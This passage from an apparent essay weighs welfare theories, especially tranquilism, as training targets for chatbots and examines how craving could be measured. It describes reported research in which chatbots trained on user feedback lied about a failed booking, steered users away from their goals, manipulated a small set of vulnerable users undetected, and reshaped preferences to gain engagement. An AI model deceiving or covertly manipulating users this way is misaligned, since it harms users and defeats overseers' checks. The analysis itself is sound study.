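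Mathison borrows a test from the philosopher L. W. Sumner that would rule out minimalism. It requires a complete theory of welfare to include things that are good in themselves, things that are bad in themselves, and a neutral middle. In support, Mathison imagines going out for ice cream and being stopped by excruciating back pain. The trouble is clearly more than a missed ice cream, so some things must be bad in themselves. But minimalists already agree with that. To challenge them, the example would have to show that something is good in itself, perhaps by giving an ice cream to someone who lacks nothing. A minimalist would reply that the person was probably a little hungry or bored, which is plausible for ice cream but less plausible for great joy.

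Gloor also considers moments of great joy, such as holding one's newborn child, winning a world championship, or reuniting with the love of one's life after years of forced separation. It seems absurd that these are no better than sitting quietly. Gloor replies that such moments matter to people because they bring together the purposes of a whole life. If trickery and false memories produced the same feelings, the experiences would lose much of their appeal, and the remaining difference between them and sitting quietly would be more like the difference between pizza and potatoes.

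This reply is somewhat persuasive, because many people do care whether an achievement is real. But pleasure seems to keep much of its value without the achievement. When Weijers asked people about Boris, whose life in a machine was far more enjoyable than his real one, more than half did not choose reality for him. A tranquilist could suggest that this was because Boris had fewer cravings in the machine. The survey did not separate that explanation from the pleasure he felt, but the story was about how enjoyable his experiences were, so people probably had enjoyment in mind.

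### Looking forward to things

Someone planning a holiday may enjoy imagining an experience they do not have. If this is craving, some cravings are pleasant and tranquilism is wrong about them. Gloor replies that it is not craving, because the planner already feels good and has no need for the present moment to change.

This is a fair description of the planner, but it affects how the target applies. Two people may long equally for the same holiday, and only the one who finds the present inadequate counts as craving it. Likewise, the tenant's craving score of −20 for the extra fifty minutes depends on the earlier assumption that the tenant waited impatiently for each reply. If the waiting was eager and pleasant, the score rises to zero, and staying is no worse than going to bed.

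It also brings tranquilism close to a version of hedonism that counts displeasure and ignores pleasure. If longing is bad only when it feels bad, it may be unclear whether the harm comes from the craving or the bad feeling. Gloor would answer that the feeling is bad because of the need for change. That may be right, but most everyday cases would get the same score under both accounts.

Some people put off eating during the day to enjoy dinner at a good restaurant more. Their hunger in the afternoon may be partly pleasant, but some of it is surely craving. Under tranquilism, that craving makes their day worse, and the extra enjoyment at dinner does not make up for it. Yet they know what the hunger is like and choose it anyway, often more than once, so it is hard to call this a mistake. Gloor would not have to call it one, since enjoying dinner may be one of their goals. Gloor also admits that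 people who often feel a restless, happy drive may find tranquilism less convincing than people who often struggle with cravings do.

### Apathy

Depression can take away people's interest in changing anything. The writer Andrew Solomon, whom Tully quotes, published his first novel to good reviews during a depression and felt only "nullity". Someone who is miserable and wants nothing seems to be in a bad state without craving.

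Gloor distinguishes craving from drive. Depressed people may lack the hope or willpower to act but still urgently need to feel different. If they did not need this, Gloor argues, we would not call the feeling bad. The distinction probably fits many people with depression, but the last step assumes that every bad feeling involves craving, which is what the objection disputes.

Viktor Frankl's fellow prisoners, whom Tully uses as a case against desire theories, may be an even harder case for tranquilism. If they wanted nothing, desire theorists and tranquilists would both give them a score of zero, which is neutral for a desire theorist but the best possible score for a tranquilist.

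Desire theorists can at least look for frustrated desires that the prisoners did not feel:

- Depression might hide desires without destroying them, since many come back when people recover. Tully doubts that satisfying a hidden desire does any good. If depression has removed your taste for lasagne and a friend cooks it for you, you don't seem to gain anything.
- The prisoners might have wanted to want things again. Tully replies that mistreatment could bring an animal to the same state, and an animal probably has no desires about its desires.
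- A fully informed version of the prisoner might want to be free. But if that version starts from a person who cares about nothing, Tully sees no reason why information alone would create a desire.

None of these replies is available to a tranquilist, because a craving has to be felt at the time. A tranquilist can only say that the prisoners did feel cravings that nobody could see. This may well be true. Frankl wrote that they accepted punishments "without seeming to feel them", which describes how they appeared to him. But even if every real prisoner felt some craving, someone in such a state could be free of it, and it would be very odd to think that person was having the best possible experience.

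Buddhists can avoid this result. Their ideal, the awakened person, has no craving but still acts, feels pleasure and has compassion for others. An apathetic prisoner also has no craving but does none of these things. If the awakened person is better off, something other than freedom from craving must explain why.

### Is unconsciousness as good as bliss?

Tranquilism ranks moments of experience, so its definition doesn't cover dreamless sleep. Gloor thinks it extends naturally to the view that unconsciousness is as good as the best experiences. If something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, an unconscious person has no problems.

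Epicurus used a similar idea to argue against the fear of death. He held that death is nothing to us because good and bad require awareness, which death ends. Critics reply that death can be bad for people by depriving them of good experiences. Gloor thinks this is a strong reply to a hedonist, for whom a shorter happy life contains less pleasure. It fails against a tranquilist, who believes that missing an experience does not in itself make a person worse off.

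A tranquilist who dropped the extension and said that contentment is better than unconsciousness would be treating contentment as good in itself. More of it would then be a benefit, and the view would no longer be minimalist. The tranquilist could instead refuse to compare the two, but then the craving score could not be used to decide whether the tenant should chat contentedly or go to sleep.

The implication is easy to accept for a single night, since most people fall asleep without regret, but much harder to accept for a whole life. An operation under general anaesthetic would be as good for someone as their wedding day, and a person who fell into a permanent coma at thirty would lose no well-being. Epicurus did not welcome conclusions like this. He thought it foolish to say that it would be better not to have been born, and wrote that a wise person seeks the most pleasant life, not just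 the longest.

Someone who believes that contentment has no upper limit worth caring about could keep much of the view while giving pleasure a little weight. Even a very small weight would rank the wedding day above the anaesthetic, but it would also let a large enough amount of mild pleasure outweigh torture again, unless suffering had a priority that no amount of pleasure could overcome.

### One part of an ethics or the whole of it

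Gloor offers tranquilism as an account of how good an experience is, not as a complete moral theory. People also have goals that are not about their experiences, such as raising children, helping strangers or finishing a piece of work, and achieving those goals may matter in itself. If so, a coma at thirty can be a tragedy because it ends everything the person was trying to do, even if it makes no moment of their experience worse.

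If freedom from craving were all that mattered, an empty world would be better than a world with billions of happy people and one headache, and creating happy people would never be good in itself. Gloor concedes that this view gives counterintuitive answers when goals matter a great deal, for instance about whether to kill happy people who want to go on living if that would prevent a small amount of suffering. These extreme results are a good reason not to treat freedom from craving as the only thing that matters.

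Antifrustrationism handles killing better, because death frustrates a strong preference of anyone who wants to live. It has similar implications about creating people. In *Is God Our Benefactor?*, Karlsen (2013) argues that causing people to exist cannot benefit them, and that if antifrustrationism is the correct theory of welfare, the idea of a benevolent creator is incoherent.

Suppose a care assistant uses a chatbot to study for a nursing qualification. On 300 evenings over two years, the student longs to stop, with five units of craving each time, so studying has a craving score of −1,500. Passing the exam improves that score only by preventing later cravings. Unless that reduction is large, the target taken alone favours giving up the course, however much the student wants to be a nurse.

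A designer who follows Gloor's advice and treats tranquilism as one part of a larger view would count the student's goal as well. The simplest way is to add a second term:

*Combined score = w × craving score + value of goals achieved or frustrated*

Here *w* is the weight on craving. Becoming a nurse has to be worth more than 1,500 units to justify the evenings of longing if *w* is 1, and more than 150 if *w* is 0.1. Gloor proposes no value for *w*, and one can't be derived from the definition of craving. The designer also has to decide which of the student's goals count, so the disputes about informed, second-order and global preferences apply here too.

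The second term could count achieved goals as gains, in which case the student benefits by becoming a nurse. If it counts only frustrated goals, as on Fehige's view, losing the ambition would be just as good for the student as achieving it.

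## What would a capable optimizer do with each target?

Gloor wants people's goals to count alongside their cravings because judging actions by craving alone would favor some that hardly anyone would accept. The other two targets need similar protection, because a system that searches widely enough for a high score will find ways to get one that have little to do with helping anyone.

### Three ways to deal with a letter

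The tenant's letter can serve as an illustration, with new invented numbers. The tenant opens the chatbot wanting the letter finished, and that desire has strength 6. The designers can choose between three policies, or rules for how the chatbot behaves:

- **Policy A** helps with the letter and stops. The tenant gets 5 units of pleasure and feels 1 unit of craving while waiting for the draft.
- **Policy B** helps with the letter, then creates five new desires of strength 3, such as wanting to know what the flatmate's old messages really meant. It fulfils four of them. The tenant gets 8 units of pleasure and feels 4 of craving.
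- **Policy C** talks the tenant out of wanting the letter by remarking that landlords rarely pay and the sum is hardly worth the trouble. The tenant gets 2 units of pleasure and feels no craving.

| | Hedonic score | Preference score | Craving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helps and stops | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| B: helps, then creates desires | 8 | 6 + 12 − 3 = 15 | −4 |
| C: talks the tenant out of it | 2 | 0 | 0 |

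Policy A, the one most people would hope for, doesn't come first in any column. B has the highest hedonic and preference scores, and C has the highest craving score. C's preference score is zero because the tenant no longer has the wish, so it is neither fulfilled nor frustrated. Fehige's antifrustrationist score would be lower for B, which leaves one desire frustrated, but the same for A and C.

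Different numbers could change the order. For example, if the tenant felt no impatience under policy A, A and C would tie on the craving score. But the incentives behind B and C don't depend on these particular numbers, and those incentives matter more as systems get better at changing what people feel and want.

### Stimulating pleasure directly

Helping people with letters is a slow way to produce pleasure. A system that could act on the brain directly would get a better hedonic score by stimulating pleasure and leaving out the rest of life. This is called wireheading, after the image of a wire running into the brain. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, which gives people the impression of writing a novel, wireheading would not need to simulate any activity to produce the pleasure.

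Only a short-sighted optimizer would let a wirehead starve, since a capable one would keep the body fed to make the pleasure last. A committed hedonist has to say that this result is excellent for the person, provided the pleasure is real.

However, the optimizer might not produce real pleasure. It has to measure pleasure, and if it did so by how eagerly people came back for more, it could stimulate wanting instead, as the laser did in the rats that sought out an electrified rod, and so fail even on the hedonic target.

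Even without a laser to stimulate neurons, designers of chatbots and feeds can build what *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) calls super-stimuli, which arouse our desires more strongly than anything in our ancestors' environment did. Lehman's examples are cheesecake, pornography and social media. *Machine Love* illustrates the danger with a simulated world whose inhabitant has five levels of need, from shelter up to fulfilling its potential. Each useful square in this world attracts the inhabitant with a certain strength and meets a need at a certain rate.

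In the supportive version of the world, the most attractive squares are also the most nourishing. The adversarial version adds squares that attract the inhabitant strongly with the promise of belonging but meet that need slowly. Because Lehman designed this version to raise engagement while reducing flourishing, it shows how this can happen, but not how often it happens to people.

### Making desires in order to fulfil them

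An optimizer for the preference target can raise its score cheaply by following policy B. Suppose it creates *n* new desires of strength *s* and fulfils a share *f* of them:

*Change in preference score = nsf − ns(1 − f) = ns(2f − 1)*

For policy B, this is 5 × 3 × 0.6 = 9, which brings the total to 15 when added to the 6 points for the letter. New desires raise the score whenever the system can fulfil more than half of them, and there is no limit to how many it can gain from creating. Ten more rounds would add 90 points. The desires that add the most points are strong, frequent and easy to fulfil, like the desire for another dose in Parfit's example of the addictive drug.

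Under the formula, the system can also raise the expected score by removing a desire that has less than an even chance of fulfilment. Suppose the tenant wants the deposit back, with strength 6, and has a 30% chance of getting it. Keeping that desire has an expected score of 6 × (0.6 − 1) = −2.4, while giving it up scores zero. An optimizer for the preference target would then select something like policy C and supply easier desires afterward.

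Creating desires isn't always objectionable. A teacher who gets a pupil interested in chess creates desires and helps to fulfil them. Heathwood even accepted that a pill giving someone new and better-fulfilled desires could improve their life. But an interest in chess counts no more toward the preference score than an equally strong wish to see a badge appear on a screen.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots already change what people want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship than a month with a distant one did. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another randomized trial, in which people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI or a human about personal issues. The paper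 reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

Neither result shows that a chatbot set out to change anyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalized system could gradually move users towards commercially or politically useful preferences. It calls this "preference laundering", because the system would seem to serve the user's wishes when those wishes had come from the system.

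### Sedation and lowered hopes

One advantage of the craving score is that it can't rise above zero, so the system gains nothing by keeping a user online once they are at ease. But anyone awake may crave something later, so a system that minimizes craving over years still has a reason to intervene. Sedation is the surest way to prevent craving, and on Gloor's extended view an unconscious person lacks nothing that the best experiences would offer.

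A chatbot can't administer sedatives, but it can distract people or lower their hopes. For Gloor, it doesn't matter how a craving ends, so both tactics meet the craving target as well as helping does. They may even work better, because a finished letter could leave the tenant waiting anxiously for the landlord's answer for three weeks, while a discouraging remark would end the craving that evening.

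Training for satisfaction can have the same effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well, so it soothes Alice's. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

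*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced something close to policy C. The researchers trained a small language model as a chatbot, using thumbs up and thumbs down from another model that played the users. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot lied that the booking had gone through or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

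The researchers then removed training conversations that a separate model judged harmful. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but a user who has lost interest in a trip has no reason to check whether the booking tool worked.

The simulated users gave feedback that rewarded this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would do the same. But it shows that training can produce policy C even if nobody chooses freedom from craving as the target. A chatbot that can't give someone what they want may still get a good rating by changing what they want.

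### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has scaled it back to fit what they can get. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983; online edition 2016), uses the story against the utilitarian idea that we should judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, yet if we count only his present wants, keeping them from him does no harm.

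Elster objects to how the preference forms. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen is more concerned with the conditions that people adapt to. Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's observation that someone who is ill, hungry and homeless can still score highly on happiness or fulfilled desires after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". With scores already that high, an optimizer would have no reason to find the person a home.

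The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further and holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001), she defends a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, even though many women have not wanted some of them for themselves. Her main protection against paternalism is to give people these opportunities without requiring them to use them. She concedes that this still relies on an ideal of critical choice that many people's lives don't reflect.

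These worries apply to AI systems that learn from behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, cites Sen in arguing that a system trained on people's choices could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. A careers chatbot that learned from those choices might suggest less ambitious options to teenagers from poorer families and get good ratings for it.

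But observers can easily see adaptation where there is none. Robeyns cites Serene Khader's warning that they may mistake a lack of real options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A care assistant who drops a nursing course may have lost hope, or decided that two years of evenings with the children are worth more. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who finds only limited evidence that adaptation is common in poor countries.

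Scaling back one's desires can also be wise, as Epicurus thought. Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference should settle whether it is worth pursuing. Elster opens his chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

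Kolm's remark applies well to the letter. A tenant who decides that the money isn't worth the worry has done what Epicurus might have recommended. A tenant who gives up because the chatbot wrongly said that landlords rarely pay is like the fox, except that the false belief came from the chatbot. Both tenants may be equally calm, and the craving score doesn't distinguish between them. Bruckner's test would help only if the second tenant could judge the new preference without relying on what the chatbot had said.

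### Counting only what the user wanted beforehand

An obvious repair is to ignore any desire that the system creates and keep counting any that it removes. Craving still counts against the score:

*Repaired score = prior desires fulfilled − prior desires frustrated − craving*

Policy A now scores 6 − 1 = 5. B scores 6 − 4 = 2, because its new desires add nothing to the score and the craving they bring still counts against it. C scores −6, because the tenant wanted the letter at the start and never got it. The repair therefore ranks the policies in the order most people would expect.

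The repaired score gives the wrong answer when people have good reason to change their minds. Suppose the chatbot suggests checking the bank account, and the tenant finds that the landlord returned the deposit yesterday. The tenant happily abandons the letter, but the repaired score is −6, the same as for policy C. A designer can easily fix this case by counting the wish for the deposit instead, since the letter was only a means to it. More generally, a designer could count what people would have wanted at the start if they had known the facts.

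In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people also change what they value for its own sake. They may learn to appreciate an art form or adopt a new way of life, and their later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones. Suppose the tenant at first wants help writing a cutting message to the old flatmate but, after talking about the quarrel, wants to make peace. The repaired score counts this change as a failure, even if the tenant is glad about it a year later.

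Pursuing old preferences can also trap people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A system optimizing for those preferences would keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system optimizing for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The craving term in the repaired score might reflect Derek's misery, but it would have to outweigh his old ambition to change what the system does.

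A designer could avoid freezing people's preferences by updating the list of prior desires every day, but policy B would then overtake policy A on the second day. On Monday, B scores 2 and A scores 5. If the five desires that B created are still there on Tuesday, they count as prior desires. If B again fulfils four of them and causes 4 units of craving, it scores 12 − 3 − 4 = 5. A has created no new desires, so it scores zero on Tuesday. Over two days B leads by 7 to 5, and its lead grows every day after that. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining a reward model at intervals, since people whose preferences a system has already shaped may ask for more of the same.

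### Which preferences should judge the result?

The usual mathematical model of an AI system's task has a single reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that might happen. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each state of mind the user could be in. The system's actions can change the user's state of mind, so someone has to decide which reward function to use when evaluating each action.

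In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes them, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure has a reward of +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, converting him yields a positive total reward from the third step onwards. If it scores every moment by his original preferences, it should leave him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, under either rule it should keep him one.

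Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and all of them either reward influence that people may not want or forbid too much.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks old preferences in |
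| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on AI improving people's preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer thinks correct | The designer has to choose the set |
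| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

The last of these is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and it rejects any permitted policy that another permitted one clearly improves on. If the tenant could end up either wanting the letter or not caring about it, policy A passes, because it is better than doing nothing for the first version of the tenant and no worse for the second. But if the tenant could also come to side with the landlord, A fails, because that version would rather the chatbot had done nothing.

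Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first exposure has a negative reward. But it may choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss, but also for the later reward from converting Bob.

These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences would change. This makes their negative conclusion more persuasive. Better data on the tenant could show how each policy would change the tenant's wishes, but it wouldn't settle which version of the tenant should judge the outcome.

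### Describing a good assistant instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences shouldn't be the target. They propose training a general-purpose assistant to meet standards of good assistance that society would have to negotiate. The assistant would admit being unsure what the person wants, leave difficult choices to them and not try to optimize their life. It would let their values change through reflection or exploration but not manipulate them. Individual preferences would still matter as information about how to help.

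They argue that much existing training already works this way, since raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and true, not whether they would enjoy it. Under this approach, a good assistant writes the letter the tenant asked for and stops, without adding up pleasure or fulfilled desires.

It is less clear what a good assistant does when people come to it wanting to change, as they do with a tutor or a therapist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues permit "normatively acceptable" change, but a designer still has to say which changes qualify. One advantage of the proposal is that people can discuss this one role at a time. They may agree on what a tutor should do without first agreeing on a theory of well-being.

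In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that a cautious test like unambiguous desirability would often recommend doing nothing. In their view, AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They suggest that a system should improve the user's estimated well-being only within constraints. One limits the conflict the system creates between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values. Another requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when looking back at the end.

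The limit on conflict would probably catch policy B if the new desires kept the tenant from a planned night's sleep. Neither of these constraints would reliably catch policy C, since a tenant who no longer wants the letter may feel no conflict or regret. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate, which would rule out the false remark about landlords, but a discouraging remark can be true. Their framework is a mathematical sketch, and designers would still have to decide how much influence to allow.

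### Which failure is worst, and which is easiest to notice?

Wireheading and sedation would be the most extreme failures, because either could replace almost everything else in a person's life. They would also be the easiest to notice. Relatives would see that someone had stopped working, eating with the family or waking up, and they could object even if the person did not.

Induced desires are the most likely failure for a company that earns money from engagement. They are hard to notice in ordinary product data because they look like success. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still do well on standard engagement measures. Meta discovered from a fall in engagement that its twelfth version had learned to please the reward model,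 but policy B would make engagement rise.

A company could look for induced desires by comparing users with similar people who don't have the product. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting changes in users' preferences before releasing a recommender. They train a model on past choices and use it to compare how preferences would develop under the recommender and under a baseline, such as random recommendations. In their simulations, a recommender penalized for shifting preferences away from the baseline avoided manipulating users and still generated engagement. But the method would also penalize a recommender that introduced people to music they came to love, and nobody knows how well it would work outside a simulation.

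People with induced desires can often still complain. The tenant who chats until eleven may be annoyed the next morning about the lost sleep. Lowered hopes are harder to detect because they remove the wish that would have prompted a complaint. A tenant whose hopes have been lowered goes to bed on time, feels calm and may give the chatbot a thumbs up. The bookings experiment supports this concern, since a filter that stopped the chatbot from lying did not stop it from discouraging users.

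Ordinary safety tests may miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues found that their most manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, yet the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide the harm almost completely.

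Lowered hopes are probably the worst of the failures a chatbot could cause today, at least when the hope is important. Losing interest in a small deposit does little harm, but a person who wrongly gives up on a nursing career or a medical appointment may lose years without ever knowing that the chatbot played a part. To catch this, a developer could record what users say they want at the start, check later which goals they have dropped, and have a reviewer read the conversations where that happened. A change of mind would not prove manipulation, but the reviewer could see whether the chatbot had given the user a true and relevant reason.

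## Can craving be measured well enough to train on?

Researchers can measure craving well enough to compare two versions of a chatbot across several hundred users, but probably not well enough to identify which replies made a user crave more, as training on craving would require. Developers have hardly tried to measure craving for this purpose. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a perspective article from November 2026, notes that evidence on the long-term effects of AI is not yet used systematically in training or evaluation.

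### Asking people how much they crave

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. For *Mobile Phone Craving in Spain* (de-Sola, Mestre-Pintó and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Spanish adults rated eight statements about a moment when they cannot use their phone, each from 1 to 10. Total scores can range from 8 to 80, and they averaged 34 with a standard deviation of 16. People aged 16 to 35 scored highest.

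People answered the eight statements very consistently (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the questionnaire measures something, but it may not be craving in Gloor's sense, because people answer by imagining being without their phone. Someone who always has their phone but would panic without it might score 70 and still get through the day without craving, while someone who scrolls restlessly for hours might score 20. Scores also rise with anxiety and depression, so a lower score could mean that people had become less anxious for reasons unrelated to their phones.

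*The fear in desire* uses a questionnaire that comes closer to measuring craving. Respondents report how often they have intrusive thoughts about social networks, imagine using them and feel a strong urge to do so.

Questionnaires about chatbots are newer and less precise. Vasiliu counts at least seven for problematic use, each supported by only a few studies. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* combines compulsive consultation with excessive trust in the answers and difficulty functioning without the chatbot. A developer could lower that score by making users trust the chatbot less, without changing how much they craved it. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* uses craving questions written about romantic partners, with the partner replaced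 by AI. Five experts approved the wording, but their approval doesn't show that teenagers have the same feeling about both.

The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found this problem throughout the 37 studies it covers. Researchers use "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and their questions often don't match their definitions. The reviewers had to re-sort the studies by whether the questions were about compulsion, emotional attachment, or letting AI do one's thinking.

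### Asking at the moment it happens

People also misremember their cravings. Researchers can avoid this with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to report what they feel right then. According to *Tackling Cravings in Medical Weight Management*, researchers most often measure craving with a single rating, which is quick enough for tracking changes over time.

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), the best-known study of everyday desires, used this method. Seven times a day for a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, were prompted to report whether they had a desire, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their goals, and whether they had resisted it or acted on it. Of the 7,827 desires they reported, 53% did not conflict with their goals at all, and they tried to resist 42%. On average, they acted on 17% of the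 desires they resisted and 70% of those they did not.

The correlation between a desire's strength and how much it conflicted with the person's goals was 0.0003, effectively zero. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, while desires for non-alcoholic drinks were stronger than average and caused the least conflict. Training a product to reduce strong desires would therefore put more weight on thirst than on smoking. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs*, a review of desire and well-being, concludes that acting on everyday desires usually makes people feel better.

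Hofmann and colleagues told participants that a desire meant a craving, urge or longing. They didn't ask whether people needed the present moment to be different, so someone happily looking forward to lunch and someone who couldn't bear to wait might have given the same answers. The Qwantify app came closer to measuring this difference by asking separately about wanting, mood and restlessness. A developer could combine those answers, or add a direct question such as "Did you need this moment to be different?"

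Qwantify also shows how hard it is to keep people answering. In Wilson-Mendenhall, Condon and colleagues' *The Qwantify app dataset* (2022), 620 unpaid volunteers responded to at least one alert, but only 39% of them completed 50. Those who did were older, better educated and more likely to meditate. Hofmann and colleagues got a 92% response rate, but they paid participants. If the users with the strongest cravings stop answering first, a company will underestimate craving. Qwantify was also anonymous, which made it easier for people to disclose private desires, whereas a chatbot company usually knows who is answering.

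Training on reports of craving would penalize some good products even if the sampling were accurate. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* analyses 41,461 reports, 34% of which described a self-control conflict. Most of these conflicts were about starting or continuing something worthwhile, and about a fifth were about resisting a temptation. Half of the conflicts over continuing involved studying. A care assistant who longs to stop revising for a nursing exam would report a lot of craving while using a good tutoring chatbot.

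### Regret, unwanted use and the price of a limit

A company could instead ask users a week later whether they were glad they had spent the time. Regret is a considered judgement, so it is better evidence for the preference target than for the craving target. The tenant might regret an hour of calm conversation because of the lost sleep, or forget an hour of restless typing.

Anwar and colleagues suggest a way to detect something like regret from data that many platforms already have. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. If the two weights are λ(rating) and λ(choice), then:

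*Choice score − rating score = (λ(rating) − λ(choice)) × (temptation − enrichment)*

The cat video from the earlier example has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. If people give enrichment a weight of 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating, with the rest going to temptation, the video has a choice score of 4.75 and a rating score of 2.25. The gap of 2.5 is positive, which means the video is more tempting than enriching. The talk on language models has a gap of −3. In practice, a platform has to estimate the weights, and choices and ratings don't come on a common scale. The assumption that people give enrichment more weight when rating may also fail for chatbots, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies highly even with time to think.

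Another signal is use that people tried to avoid. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), the Würzburg participants gave in to 42% of the desires for media that they had tried to resist, the highest rate for any kind of desire. This signal excludes use that people are content with, including most ordinary habits, but it does not seem to give early warning of addiction. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures* tracked similar lapses and addictive behaviour over six years and found no evidence that either increased the other, though only about half of the original sample was still answering the daily questions by the last round.

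Users could also show how much they mind their own use by giving up money for a way to limit it, as participants did in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Giving up money makes their answer more credible, although a few dollars mean less to a rich person than to a poor one. What people would pay or give up to *use* a product is closer to a measure of wanting. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá who, under certain conditions, found AI tools more reinforcing than money. This shows that they were strongly drawn to the tools, but not whether they minded.

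A company under pressure to improve any of these signals could do so without helping its users, and measuring each signal requires private information about them.

| Signal | A way to improve it without helping | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Craving questionnaire | Teach users to describe urges as enthusiasm | Answers that resemble a mental health record |
| Experience sampling | Send the questions just after a conversation, when the urge has passed | Moods and desires several times a day |
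| Delayed regret | End on a warm note, or flatter people about how they spent the time | Which earlier conversation each answer is about |
| Use people tried to avoid | Discourage them from setting limits | Their private goals and lapses |
| Payment for limits | Persuade them that limits don't work | Their spending choices and usage records |

Phone sensors could replace some of the questions. *Mobile Assessments of Mood, Cognition, Smartphone-Based Sensor Activity, and Variability in Craving* reports that, among young inpatients with substance use disorders in Norway, repeated measures of impulsivity and mood helped explain how strongly patients craved, as did their phones' battery use. An app that could detect craving this way could also send a notification when its users were least able to resist.

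### When the harm comes weeks after the reply

Suppose the tenant talks to the chatbot on twenty evenings, gets forty replies each evening and reports much stronger cravings at the end of the month. Any of the 800 replies might have contributed, or none of them, if the tenant was lonely that month for other reasons.

Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, meaning that it is hard to work out which action led to a later result. The problem gets worse as the delay grows, because feedback becomes scarcer and noisier.

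A standard rule of thumb shows how much data a developer would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two randomly assigned groups, a researcher needs roughly:

*People per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²*

Scores on the Spanish phone questionnaire had a standard deviation of 16.2. If a new version of a product raised craving by 3 points, a company could detect the change with about 470 people per version, a number it could easily recruit. Detecting a 0.3-point rise caused by one chatbot habit, such as ending replies with a question, would take about 47,000 people per group. All of them would have to answer the questionnaire weeks later, and the developer would have to repeat the test for every other habit it wanted to measure.

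### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

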